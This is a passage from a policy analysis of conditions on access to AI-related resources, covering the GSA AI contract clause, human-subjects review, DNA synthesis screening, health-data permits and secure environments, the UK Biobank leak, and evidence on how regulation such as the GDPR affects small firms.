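An early version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained strong protections for government data. Suppliers could not train models on the data, had to log any human access to it, and had to delete it at the end of the contract. They also had to report security incidents within 72 hours and use only AI developed and produced in the United States. The government could use its own benchmarks to test each system and could keep those benchmarks secret.

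The same draft would have weakened suppliers' own safety conditions. It gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A developer that forbids lawful surveillance uses could not have enforced that rule against a federal agency. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned similar limits on use.

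The draft also required suppliers to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI". It defined these as truthfulness and political neutrality, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. If an agency ended a contract because a supplier broke the principles, the supplier had to pay for removing the system.

GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft covered only large language models that process government data, and limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract. It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models. A supplier would pay removal costs only if it had failed to fix a problem after written notice. But the draft also required contractors to pass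 specific duties down to the companies that developed, hosted, adapted or delivered the model.

### Who answers for an open model

These passed-down duties caused problems for open models, which anyone can download and run. A company that publishes a model may never deal with the government or see government data, so it has no reason to sign a contract accepting the duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia told GSA the rule would therefore exclude open models from federal contracts. Microsoft also raised concerns about open models. In a July letter, both companies and more than 230 others had argued that closed models are not safe just because they are closed, since outsiders can't detect some of their failures.

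Palantir, a contractor whose platform lets agencies use other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no authority to impose it across the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) adds that most contractors buy access to a model on the developer's standard terms and can't make the developer reveal, for instance, whether it has configured the model to comply with foreign law. Yet the draft required contractors to certify this within 30 days. The coalition wanted protection for contractors whose suppliers refused to cooperate. The Professional Services Council, another trade group, called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable and asked for a phased timetable (PSC (2026)).

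GSA issued its final text at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. It used a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors now pass duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. This largely follows Nvidia's advice that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

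The final clause also treats models differently depending on how open they are. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a "fully open" model is one whose developer has published its architecture, parameters, code and datasets. Contractors don't have to pass down the requirements on foreign origin and control for these models or for open-source components. The exception doesn't cover "open-weight" models, whose developers have published the parameters but not the training code and data. Most well-known downloadable models are open-weight, because developers rarely release their training data. The distinction has some logic, since an agency can look for hidden problems more easily when it can inspect the data, but it rewards disclosure rather than safety itself.

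The clause no longer lists unbiased AI principles. A supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the order. But the government can now suspend a model at any time, and can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that nobody knows what that phrase covers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, thinks officials could still use the clause to pressure suppliers, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

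The most useful contract term for safety is probably one that requires a supplier to tell the government within seven days if it makes a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. This gives the government a chance to run its own tests and stop using the model, though it doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

### How grants spread the protection of human subjects

American universities face a much older condition on public money. In 1966 the US Public Health Service required the institutions it funded to have a committee review research on people before it began. Congress put the requirement into law in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that the same agency had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. In 1991 most federal agencies that fund such research adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule.

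An institution that wants federal money for research on people must promise in writing to follow these regulations. Its review board then examines each study, and can demand changes, reject the study or stop it later. The government doesn't have to define a safe experiment in advance, because it requires the institution to have a competent body judge each one. Many universities went further and promised to apply the same rules to all their research, whoever paid for it.

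The threat behind the condition is credible. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. Johns Hopkins received more money from the National Institutes of Health than any other university. It agreed to make changes, and officials began lifting the suspension within days.

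The condition's limits became clear in 2014, when Facebook published an experiment on nearly 700,000 users. The company had changed the mix of positive and negative posts in their feeds to see whether this affected their moods. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to review it because Facebook had collected the data. Facebook was a private company running its own experiment, so the Common Rule did not bind it.

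The rule would also miss many AI risks even at a university that follows it carefully. It protects the people a researcher studies, and under it review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A team that builds a surveillance tool from public photographs may need no approval at all. To copy this model for AI, a government would have to widen the boards' remit and find members who could judge the risks.

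### DNA orders and the reach of a purchasing condition

The US *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House science office issued in April 2024, used research grants to influence companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories but received no grants themselves. A malicious customer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus, so the framework told funding agencies to require their researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. Suppliers could choose not to screen, but they would lose their federally funded customers.

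To qualify, a supplier had to declare publicly that it followed the framework, which required it to compare each order with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it found a match, it had to check that the customer had a legitimate use for the material, and report suspicious orders. At first, screening applied to orders of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026, which would have made it harder to order a dangerous sequence in small pieces.

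The purchasing condition took effect on 26 April 2025 and lasted in that form until 5 May, when President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order was meant to make screening stricter and called for stronger enforcement, including the loss of current grants and up to five years' exclusion from federal life-science funding. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed enforcement instead of voluntary declarations. The deadline passed in August without a replacement, leaving funded researchers and their suppliers without settled rules.

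A government could use the same mechanism for compute by letting funded researchers rent only from cloud companies that check their customers. This would probably have less effect, because university laboratories are core customers for companies that sell DNA, while the largest cloud companies would lose little revenue if all their academic users left.

### Who needs the public's money

The federal government pays for more than half of the research at American universities, so a condition on grants could change how universities work. Public support for AI, however, is tiny compared with private spending. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, calculate that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) provides about as much computing power as 5,000 H100 chips. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would take about 19 months to complete a training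 run of 10²⁶ operations, even with no other users. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports that the foundation launched a centre in September 2026 to expand access to such resources. A vendor's blog post, Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, puts the award at $35 million.

Europe spends more, with €2.6 billion of investment in 19 AI Factories by EuroHPC JU's count. But in early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they expected to spend roughly $500 billion between them that year, much of it on data centres and chips. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the AI Factories investment in a little over two days.

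Conditions on public compute mainly affect universities, non-profits and young companies. These recipients can do harm, and some will grow, but they are not the developers most safety researchers worry about. A strict condition might even fall hardest on academics who study the safety of other people's models.

One advantage of AI Now's approach is that tax breaks reach the largest companies. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips for a 400-megawatt data centre. A 2025 law lets it deduct the whole cost from its taxable profits in the first year, which saves $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total, but at 8% interest, getting the money early is worth about $290 million.

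AI Now's conditions could easily cost a company more than the tax break saves it. If electricity that met the institute's standard cost an extra $20 per megawatt-hour, the data centre would pay about $70 million more each year, which would cancel out the tax break in just over four years. The company might then refuse the tax break and build without meeting the conditions. Fast-tracked permits could give the government more leverage, since a delay of several months might cost a developer more than the tax break is worth.

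Government contracts have the opposite problem. Model developers seem to want federal customers for reasons other than immediate revenue, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their models for $1 in August 2025. Contractors that build services on those models usually depend far more on government money. Palantir earns about half its revenue from governments, so it has a strong reason to comply with GSA's clause, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to someone else.

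## Permits for access to sensitive data

Hospitals, biobanks and statistics offices hold records that AI developers would like to train on. These data custodians think valuable data should go only to people and for purposes they have approved, and under supervision. Patients gave their records to a doctor or a research study, not to any company that might find a use for them, and fewer people will volunteer if a custodian loses control of their data. But once a recipient has copied a dataset, it can use the data without anyone's permission. Many custodians are therefore moving from contracts that forbid misuse to computer systems that keep the data in one place.

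### The Five Safes

Custodians often assess requests with the "Five Safes", a framework that began at the UK Office for National Statistics in 2003. Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’* sets out its five questions. The table applies them to the X-ray start-up from the first section, which now wants 200,000 hospital scans.

| Dimension | Question | The start-up's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use appropriate? | The model will help radiologists find lung disease |
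| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | Four named engineers will take the custodian's training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit misuse? | They will work on the custodian's system, not their laptops |
| Safe data | Could the data identify someone? | The custodian will remove names and exact birth dates |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | The custodian will check every file before it leaves |

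The custodian first answers each of the five questions separately. When it considers the project, it assumes it can find suitable people and a suitable setting, so the discussion doesn't stall over who is asking. Then it looks at all five answers together. Each is a matter of degree, and a strict answer to one question can make up for a lenient answer to another. For example, a custodian might let trained staff study detailed scans in a locked-down system, but publish regional totals for anyone to use.

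Under the framework, custodians still have to decide which projects to accept and how much risk to take. Ritchie thinks governments have usually been too defensive, guarding against hypothetical leaks at the expense of useful research. "Safe" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety. An output is safe if it reveals nothing about a patient, so a model that misses half the tumours can still count as safe.

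### How a secure environment works

In a secure processing environment, users run their programs where the data is held and can take out only results that have been checked. *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) describes the version planned for Europe. Each named user proves their identity and logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a hardware token. Users work with approved software and can't install anything themselves. Staff may inspect a program before the user uploads it, and the system logs everyone's activity. Users must submit results for review before taking them out.

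This review takes some skill. If the start-up wants to export the number of lung-cancer patients by town and age, a group of 400 reveals little, but a group of one 97-year-old in a village would identify her to her neighbours. The reviewer can merge small groups until each contains, say, ten people. Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal one patient's result if the first covers 50 patients and the second covers all but one of them, because anyone can subtract one table from the other.

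Users give up some convenience to get more detailed data than a custodian could safely let them download. Schlünder and colleagues warn that some environments will lack the graphics processors that demanding projects need.

### An application to the European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space. Users who need individual patients' records through the scheme will have to use these environments. Each member state must appoint a health data access body to decide on requests for data. Hospitals and most other holders of health data will have to supply data when the access body approves a request, so a hospital can't refuse simply because it objects to the company applying.

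The start-up would apply to the access body, naming everyone who will see the data. It would describe the scans it wants, the expected benefit, its safeguards and the computing resources it needs. It would also have to explain why anonymous data would not be enough. If the access body agrees, the start-up would get pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but each record still belongs to one person.

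The permitted purposes include scientific research that improves healthcare, which the regulation expressly says can involve training, testing and evaluating AI systems. Private companies can apply on this ground. Users may not use the data to set insurance premiums, make decisions about job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as weapons or addictive services. The access body also checks that applicants are qualified and considers risks to national security. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but this doesn't remove their data from projects that already have a permit.

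The access body has three months to decide, the hospitals have three months to supply the data, and the access body has two more to make it available. These deadlines add up to eight months, or 14 if the access body extends the first two. The permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once for up to ten more. The access body must delete the data from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

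If the start-up breaks the rules, the access body can revoke its permit and exclude it from the whole scheme for up to five years. It can also fine the start-up up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited use, taking personal data out of the environment, or trying to identify a patient. A company that cheats therefore risks more than losing the resource, which was the only penalty in the first section's model. Access bodies must tell each other about exclusions, so a banned company can't start again in another country. The European Commission published a draft of the technical rules for sharing this information on 1 September 2026, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).

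None of this has been possible in practice yet, because the rules start to apply in stages.

| From 26 March | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Member states must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have set requirements for secure environments |
| 2029 | Permits for most data, including health records and scans |
| 2031 | Permits for genomes, clinical trials, research cohorts and some other categories |
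| 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network |

### Whether a trained model may leave

The start-up wants to download a model, but the European Union's regulation doesn't specify whether it can. The regulation allows users to download only non-personal data, and a model can memorise some of the records it was trained on. Schlünder and colleagues wrote in 2025 that users may take out only anonymous, aggregate results, which would seem to exclude most models.

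A later guideline from the same EU-funded project, *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* (Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues, 2026), is more permissive. It would let a model leave if the access body is satisfied that the model doesn't leak personal information. If a large model is hard to assess, the guideline would have the developer train on anonymised data or use a method such as differential privacy, which adds controlled noise during training.

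Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect the result. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible set of outcomes A,

**P(model in A, with the patient's data) ≤ e^ε × P(model in A, without it)**

and the same with the two sides swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget. If ε is 0.1, including a patient makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so the finished model reveals very little about whether she was in the data. If ε is 1, the factor is 2.7. A smaller budget needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The start-up could measure this loss inside the environment by comparing the noisy model with one trained normally.

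Neither guideline is binding, and the start-up faces a serious commercial risk. It could get a permit, wait eight months, pay the fees, train a good model and then learn that it can't export the model. It should agree on an export test with the access body before it starts.

The access body could also check the model's safety at the same point. The regulation lets it attach "any specific conditions" to a permit, which might include testing the model for errors in each main patient group before export. The scans needed for that test would already be in the environment. It is uncertain whether the access body could insist on such a condition, since its main tasks concern the data and not the products people make from it.

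### Controlled access in the United States and Britain

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies more on promises. Researchers apply to use genomic data from its controlled-access repositories for a particular project, and their institution signs a data use agreement. Approved users can generally download the data to their institution's computers if the computers meet NIH's security standards.

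In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* extended these promises to AI. It treats a generative model trained on controlled data as a derivative of that data. Researchers can train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they can share it only with other approved users. They must not keep it after the project closes, though they can renew the project to continue using it. NIH explained in a related notice that generative models may memorise and leak their training data.

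The European guideline would require a review of each model and allow some to be released, whereas NIH prohibits the release of all generative models but relies on researchers to delete them, and would struggle to discover that someone had kept a copy. The restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce a result, since they can't run the model without approval. AMIA (2026), the American association for medical informatics, asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments and warned that prescriptive security standards burden institutions with few resources. It was commenting on a broader draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December. NIH does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026.

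UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. It vets researchers and has their institutions sign a contract, as NIH does, but it now also requires the researchers to work on its own cloud platform. For years before that, approved researchers downloaded the data.

In April 2026, UK Biobank found its data for sale in three listings on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. At least one listing appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba* (2026). The technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament about the listings on 23 April, three days after UK Biobank had notified the government (Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026)). Researchers at three approved institutions had received the data legitimately, and nobody had hacked the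 system.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank was told that nobody had bought the data. UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, said in *A message to our participants* that the files contained no names, addresses, dates of birth or health service numbers. UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and the individuals involved, then temporarily closed the whole platform to put a strict limit on the size of exported files. It promised to monitor exports daily and introduce an automated checking system around the end of 2026.

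UK Biobank data had leaked before. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that an investigation in March found the data exposed dozens of times on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Researchers may well have posted some of it by accident along with their software.

Collins did not say whether the listed files came from the platform or from older downloads. If they were older downloads, no change to the platform could have stopped the sale. If they came from the platform, users had been able to export data that it was built to contain. Either way, the contract gave UK Biobank grounds to punish the three institutions but no way to get the data back.

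A limit on file size should work well for ordinary statistics, which take up little space, but less well for AI models. A table with 100 two-byte measurements for each of 500,000 people takes up 100 megabytes, and so does a modest image model with 25 million four-byte parameters. A limit low enough to stop the table would also stop the model, so the custodian has to inspect the file's contents. A dishonest user could also hide patient records among a model's parameters, so it is worth inspecting the training program as well as its output.

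### The American rule on bulk data

A custodian's permit usually depends on the project, but a US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 depends mainly on the recipient's country. It restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people and companies with certain ties to them. It covers genomic data on more than 100 people, biometric identifiers (such as fingerprints) on more than 1,000, and health or financial data on more than 10,000. The rule applies even if names are removed, because the department fears that a foreign government could identify people by combining datasets. The department therefore gives less weight to de-identification than UK Biobank did in its message to volunteers.

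Under the rule, an American hospital chain can hire a Shanghai company to maintain a database of 50,000 patients' health records if the chain meets security requirements that limit the company's access to the data. Since October 2025, such a chain has also had to verify the company's identity and ownership, track the data involved, commission a yearly independent audit and keep records for ten years. Even with audits, it normally could not legally sell the same records to the company or give the company access to 101 patients' genomes. Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

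The rule can also cover AI models. In one of the department's examples, a chatbot can reproduce the health records used to train it, so selling a restricted customer a subscription counts as selling the data.

The rule exempts work done under federal grants, but NIH has separately barred countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures for NIH Controlled-Access Data*. Like the chip rules, these restrictions barely address how carefully a recipient develops AI.

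### Biological data that could make a model dangerous

The rules described so far mainly protect the people the data is about. Some biosecurity researchers want to require permits for access to data that could endanger the wider public, because an AI model trained on it might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

Some developers already leave such data out. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, the DNA model it released in 2025. As a result, the model was poor at predicting human viruses. But Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, restored some of the missing ability by further training the published model on 110 viruses that infect humans. They could do this because the sequences were public. Leaving out data therefore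 gives limited protection if anyone can download both the model and the data.

In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in *Science* a system of "biosecurity data levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that links changes in a dangerous virus to properties such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers would work on the most sensitive data in secure environments.

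The best argument for these permits is that the data they cover is scarce. Producing it takes skilled staff and specialised laboratories, so there are few sources to control, and data from future experiments can't have been copied yet. Permits would also add a check before DNA orders are screened.

There are strong objections to restricting access to genome sequences in general. Vaccine designers need much of the same information, and need it quickly. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Permits could also exclude scientists in poorer countries, where many outbreaks start, and a model might learn the dangerous patterns from related viruses that remain public. These objections are weaker against a narrow rule for new experiments on what makes a virus more dangerous, as long as reviewers can approve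 urgent work in days.

European law may instead favour open access. The European Health Data Space regulation covers data on pathogens that affect human health, and it requires holders of non-personal health data to provide it through open databases with "unrestricted access for all users". A virus's genome is usually not personal data. A government that wanted to restrict access to it would have to reconcile that aim with the regulation's aim of open access.

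### What permits can and cannot control

Developers of large language models have had little need for permits so far because they took most of their training text from public web pages, along with books, code and articles, and did not need an access body's approval to get it. A hospital can use a permit to govern a medical model trained on its records, but not a general-purpose model that learned medicine from the web.

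Even the X-ray start-up has alternatives. In 2017 NIH published more than 100,000 chest X-rays for anyone to download. Synthetic data, made by a program that imitates the patterns in real records, is another substitute. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that it isn't necessarily anonymous, because the program may reproduce details of real patients, and that making it still requires access to real records. But once a good synthetic dataset is released, developers who use it have no reason to accept the custodian's terms.

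For data that is hard to replace, a secure environment still enforces conditions much better than a contract. A custodian that relies on a contract has to discover misuse on someone else's computers, usually after copies have spread. In a secure environment, the custodian can see what the user runs and block a forbidden export. Someone could still photograph a screen, but copying 200,000 scans that way would take a very long time.

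The custodian also keeps its leverage longer than a supercomputer centre or a lender does, because when the project ends, the start-up's model is still on the custodian's system and the start-up needs approval to export it.

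## The objection that conditions slow innovation and favour large firms

Before it can sell anything, the X-ray start-up has to apply for data, train its engineers, test its model and wait, possibly for more than a year. A large medical-software company would face the same steps, but it has lawyers to handle them and revenue from other products in the meantime. Economic critics of access conditions think this difference protects large firms from the entrants most likely to challenge them.

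### Fixed costs

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A developer needs someone who understands the rules, a record-keeping system and an outside auditor whether it has one product or fifty. Suppose these cost $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, and 0.002% for one with sales of $100 billion. In practice the large company would spend more, since it has more to audit, but even if it spent 100 times as much, that would be only 0.2% of its revenue.

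In the first section's model, a recipient complies if the cost is no more than p(V − S), and V − S usually grows with the business. If losing its rented chips would cost the large company $1 billion, and the gatekeeper catches one breach in four, the company will spend up to $250 million on compliance. A small company that would lose $4 million will spend only up to $1 million. Compliance costs more than that, so the small company would gain by cheating. An honest company that would lose only $1.5 million would do without the chips, while a dishonest rival of the same size would take them and not comply.

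Economic theory also supports this objection. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, cite a model by Campbell and colleagues in which privacy regulation raises every firm's costs but hurts small and new firms most, particularly where services are free, so firms can't recover the cost through prices. They also cite Krasteva and colleagues, who show that as compliance gets more expensive for small firms, more innovation takes place inside established ones.

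### Waiting for approval

Waiting for a licence can cost a company more than the paperwork does. A start-up that spends $400,000 a month on salaries and waits six months has spent $2.4 million before it can begin.

American chip exporters have recently faced such delays. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed senior compliance staff at technology companies between January and March 2026. Of the respondents, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence, and a third reported more than 300. BIS is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, and its average in the 2023 fiscal year was 38 days. More than half of the respondents had lost business because of delays. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to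 find out where their applications stood, an expense that small firms can less easily afford.

The survey is weak evidence. Only 31 people gave substantive answers, and CSIS reached them through trade associations with an interest in the result. It can't show how small firms fared, because 94% of respondents worked for companies with more than 500 employees. Some of the delay probably reflects difficult decisions about China, since companies that sell mainly there reported a median wait of 210 days, against 135 for the others. Even 135 days is longer than the law allows, though that median comes from only seven companies.

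In November 2026, CSIS's *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) described the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, and called for steps to keep the compliance burden manageable. Two months earlier, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* had reported that penalties were rising while government training for exporters slowed. Large exporters can train their own staff, so the slowdown in free training probably hurts small ones more. Ten days after Powers's article, BIS issued the remote-access rule, with its new checks on who owns each cloud customer.

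Universities have a different problem, because under American law a laboratory can need an export licence to share controlled technology or source code with a foreign colleague in the same building. *Export Controls* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, records university officials' complaints that government guidance neglected issues more common on campus than in industry, such as research that scientists ordinarily publish. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained of particularly long delays for this kind of licence. A ten-month wait that a company can plan its sales around might force a doctoral student to change topic. This loss is hard to measure because nobody counts the papers that researchers decided not to attempt.

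### Suppliers who compete with their customers

Google rents computing power to AI developers and competes with them through its Gemini models. Microsoft and Amazon also build models, and own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. All three companies already know from their billing records how many chips a competitor rents. Under Egan and Heim's checks, they would also learn what the competitor is using the chips for, and could work out roughly when its next model will be ready.

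A cloud company could also take three extra weeks to review a competitor's documents and justify the delay as caution. It has the opposite incentive with a developer it partly owns, because strict checks could reduce the value of its stake.

Outsiders would struggle to detect either kind of bias. App stores have a similar problem, since Google and Apple decide which apps may stay. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that without more data from Google, it is nearly impossible to tell whether Google removed an app or its developer withdrew it.

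A government could reduce the conflict by having customers send their plans directly to a regulator, so that the cloud company reported only usage totals. The regulator would decide, within a fixed time, whether to refuse or cut off a customer. This would remove most of the cloud company's discretion, but it would add work for agencies like BIS, which already seems to miss its deadlines.

### What happened after the GDPR

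The best natural experiment is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to limit their use of personal data, to have a legal basis such as consent for using it, and to answer people's requests to see or delete their records. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to show advertisements, count visitors and host content. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using about 15% fewer vendors.

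Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Two firms with half the market each give 50² + 50² = 5,000, while 100 equal firms give 100. The index rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

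By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to about their original levels, although sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors and the market for those vendors was still 6% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the recovery, since the use of vendors had been growing for years and might otherwise have grown further. Regulators also fined nobody over these practices until late 2020, so some sites may have decided that they had been too careful.

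The concentration probably arose because a website that shares visitors' data takes on legal risk from its vendors, which gives it a reason to keep the ones it trusts most or can least do without. A cloud company that could face penalties over its customers might likewise prefer well-known developers, even if a small one had met every requirement.

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019, comparing the change in the EU with the change in the United States (a difference-in-differences design). If European deals fell by 10% while American deals rose by 10%, they would attribute the whole gap to the GDPR, assuming the two would otherwise have moved together. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, reports that monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to the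 United States. The fall was larger for ventures up to three years old (30.3%) and for those that relied more on data (31%, after the law took effect), and larger in the first six months than in the next six.

These results fit the fixed-cost argument, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the deal would count twice in the comparison, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gives a similar result, which makes this less of a concern.

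Later work suggests that investors' distance from Europe also mattered. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American ventures, while deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a comparison between industries that depend more and less on data, which removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally. Financing rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the more data-dependent European industries. This design is more convincing, but it provides better evidence about who invested than about how much money start-ups received.

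The most dramatic figures come from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, who tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut launches of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by nearly as much. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a new fixed cost seems to have prevented future hits as well as failures. The researchers used a model of supply and demand to estimate a long-run loss to consumers of 32%, which doesn't count any privacy benefit that users didn't notice.

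The Oxford researchers dispute that the GDPR was the main cause. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was already removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps in the Play Store fell by more than 116,000 in a single day, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps afterwards, continuing an earlier decline. Europe supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law seems an unlikely reason for so many developers to leave altogether.

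The finding on new apps is better supported, because launches fell by about half on Apple's store too. But launches on both stores began to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute the early fall to developers preparing for the law, but easy ideas for apps may also have been running out. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are good evidence that the law had a real effect, though probably a smaller one than the loss of a third of all apps.

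Unlike a check on frontier AI, the GDPR applies to companies of every size, and it can reduce revenue from targeted advertising as well as adding costs. A condition that starts at 10²⁶ operations would affect only developers that can spend more than $100 million on a training run. The GDPR studies are therefore better evidence about broad conditions, such as the 2024 proposal for identity checks on every foreign cloud account. None of the studies estimates how much harm the GDPR prevented.

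The findings on uncertainty are easier to apply. Start-ups and investors didn't know what compliance would require, and large platforms announced their own plans only around the deadline. AI developers that depend on BIS rules face similar uncertainty because the agency has rewritten them so often.

### Evidence from AI

Companies and allied governments objected strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule on economic grounds. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU by setting quotas for some member states, including Poland, but not others. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

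These objections were untested predictions by parties with something to lose. They were also more about lost sales and limited supply than the burden on small companies, whose orders would often have qualified for the rule's small-order exception. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) makes the broader economic argument that chip controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

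No published study appears to have isolated the effect of AI-specific rules on start-ups or investment. The EU's AI Act is the obvious law to study, but its duties have taken effect in stages during a worldwide boom in AI funding, so a before-and-after comparison would probably show investment rising whatever the Act's effect. Researchers could instead look for developers that stop training just below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An unusual cluster of models there would suggest that companies were giving up some capability to avoid the rules.

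### Ways to spare small firms

The simplest remedy is a high threshold. The table compares the programme's $2 million cost with the cost of renting enough chips to reach each threshold, assuming, as before, $2 per chip-hour and 40% use.

| Threshold in operations | Chip rental | Compliance as a share of rental |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 143% |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 14% |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | 1.4% |

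The fixed-cost argument has almost no force at the highest threshold, but at the lowest, the compliance programme costs more than the chips. Even at the slowest rate of progress cited in the first section, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A regulator worried about that model's capabilities could then either exempt small developers or impose checks that are expensive relative to their training costs. A high threshold is still the best way to limit the burden on small firms when conditions are aimed at the frontier, but it can't do much about dangerous capabilities that become cheap to develop.

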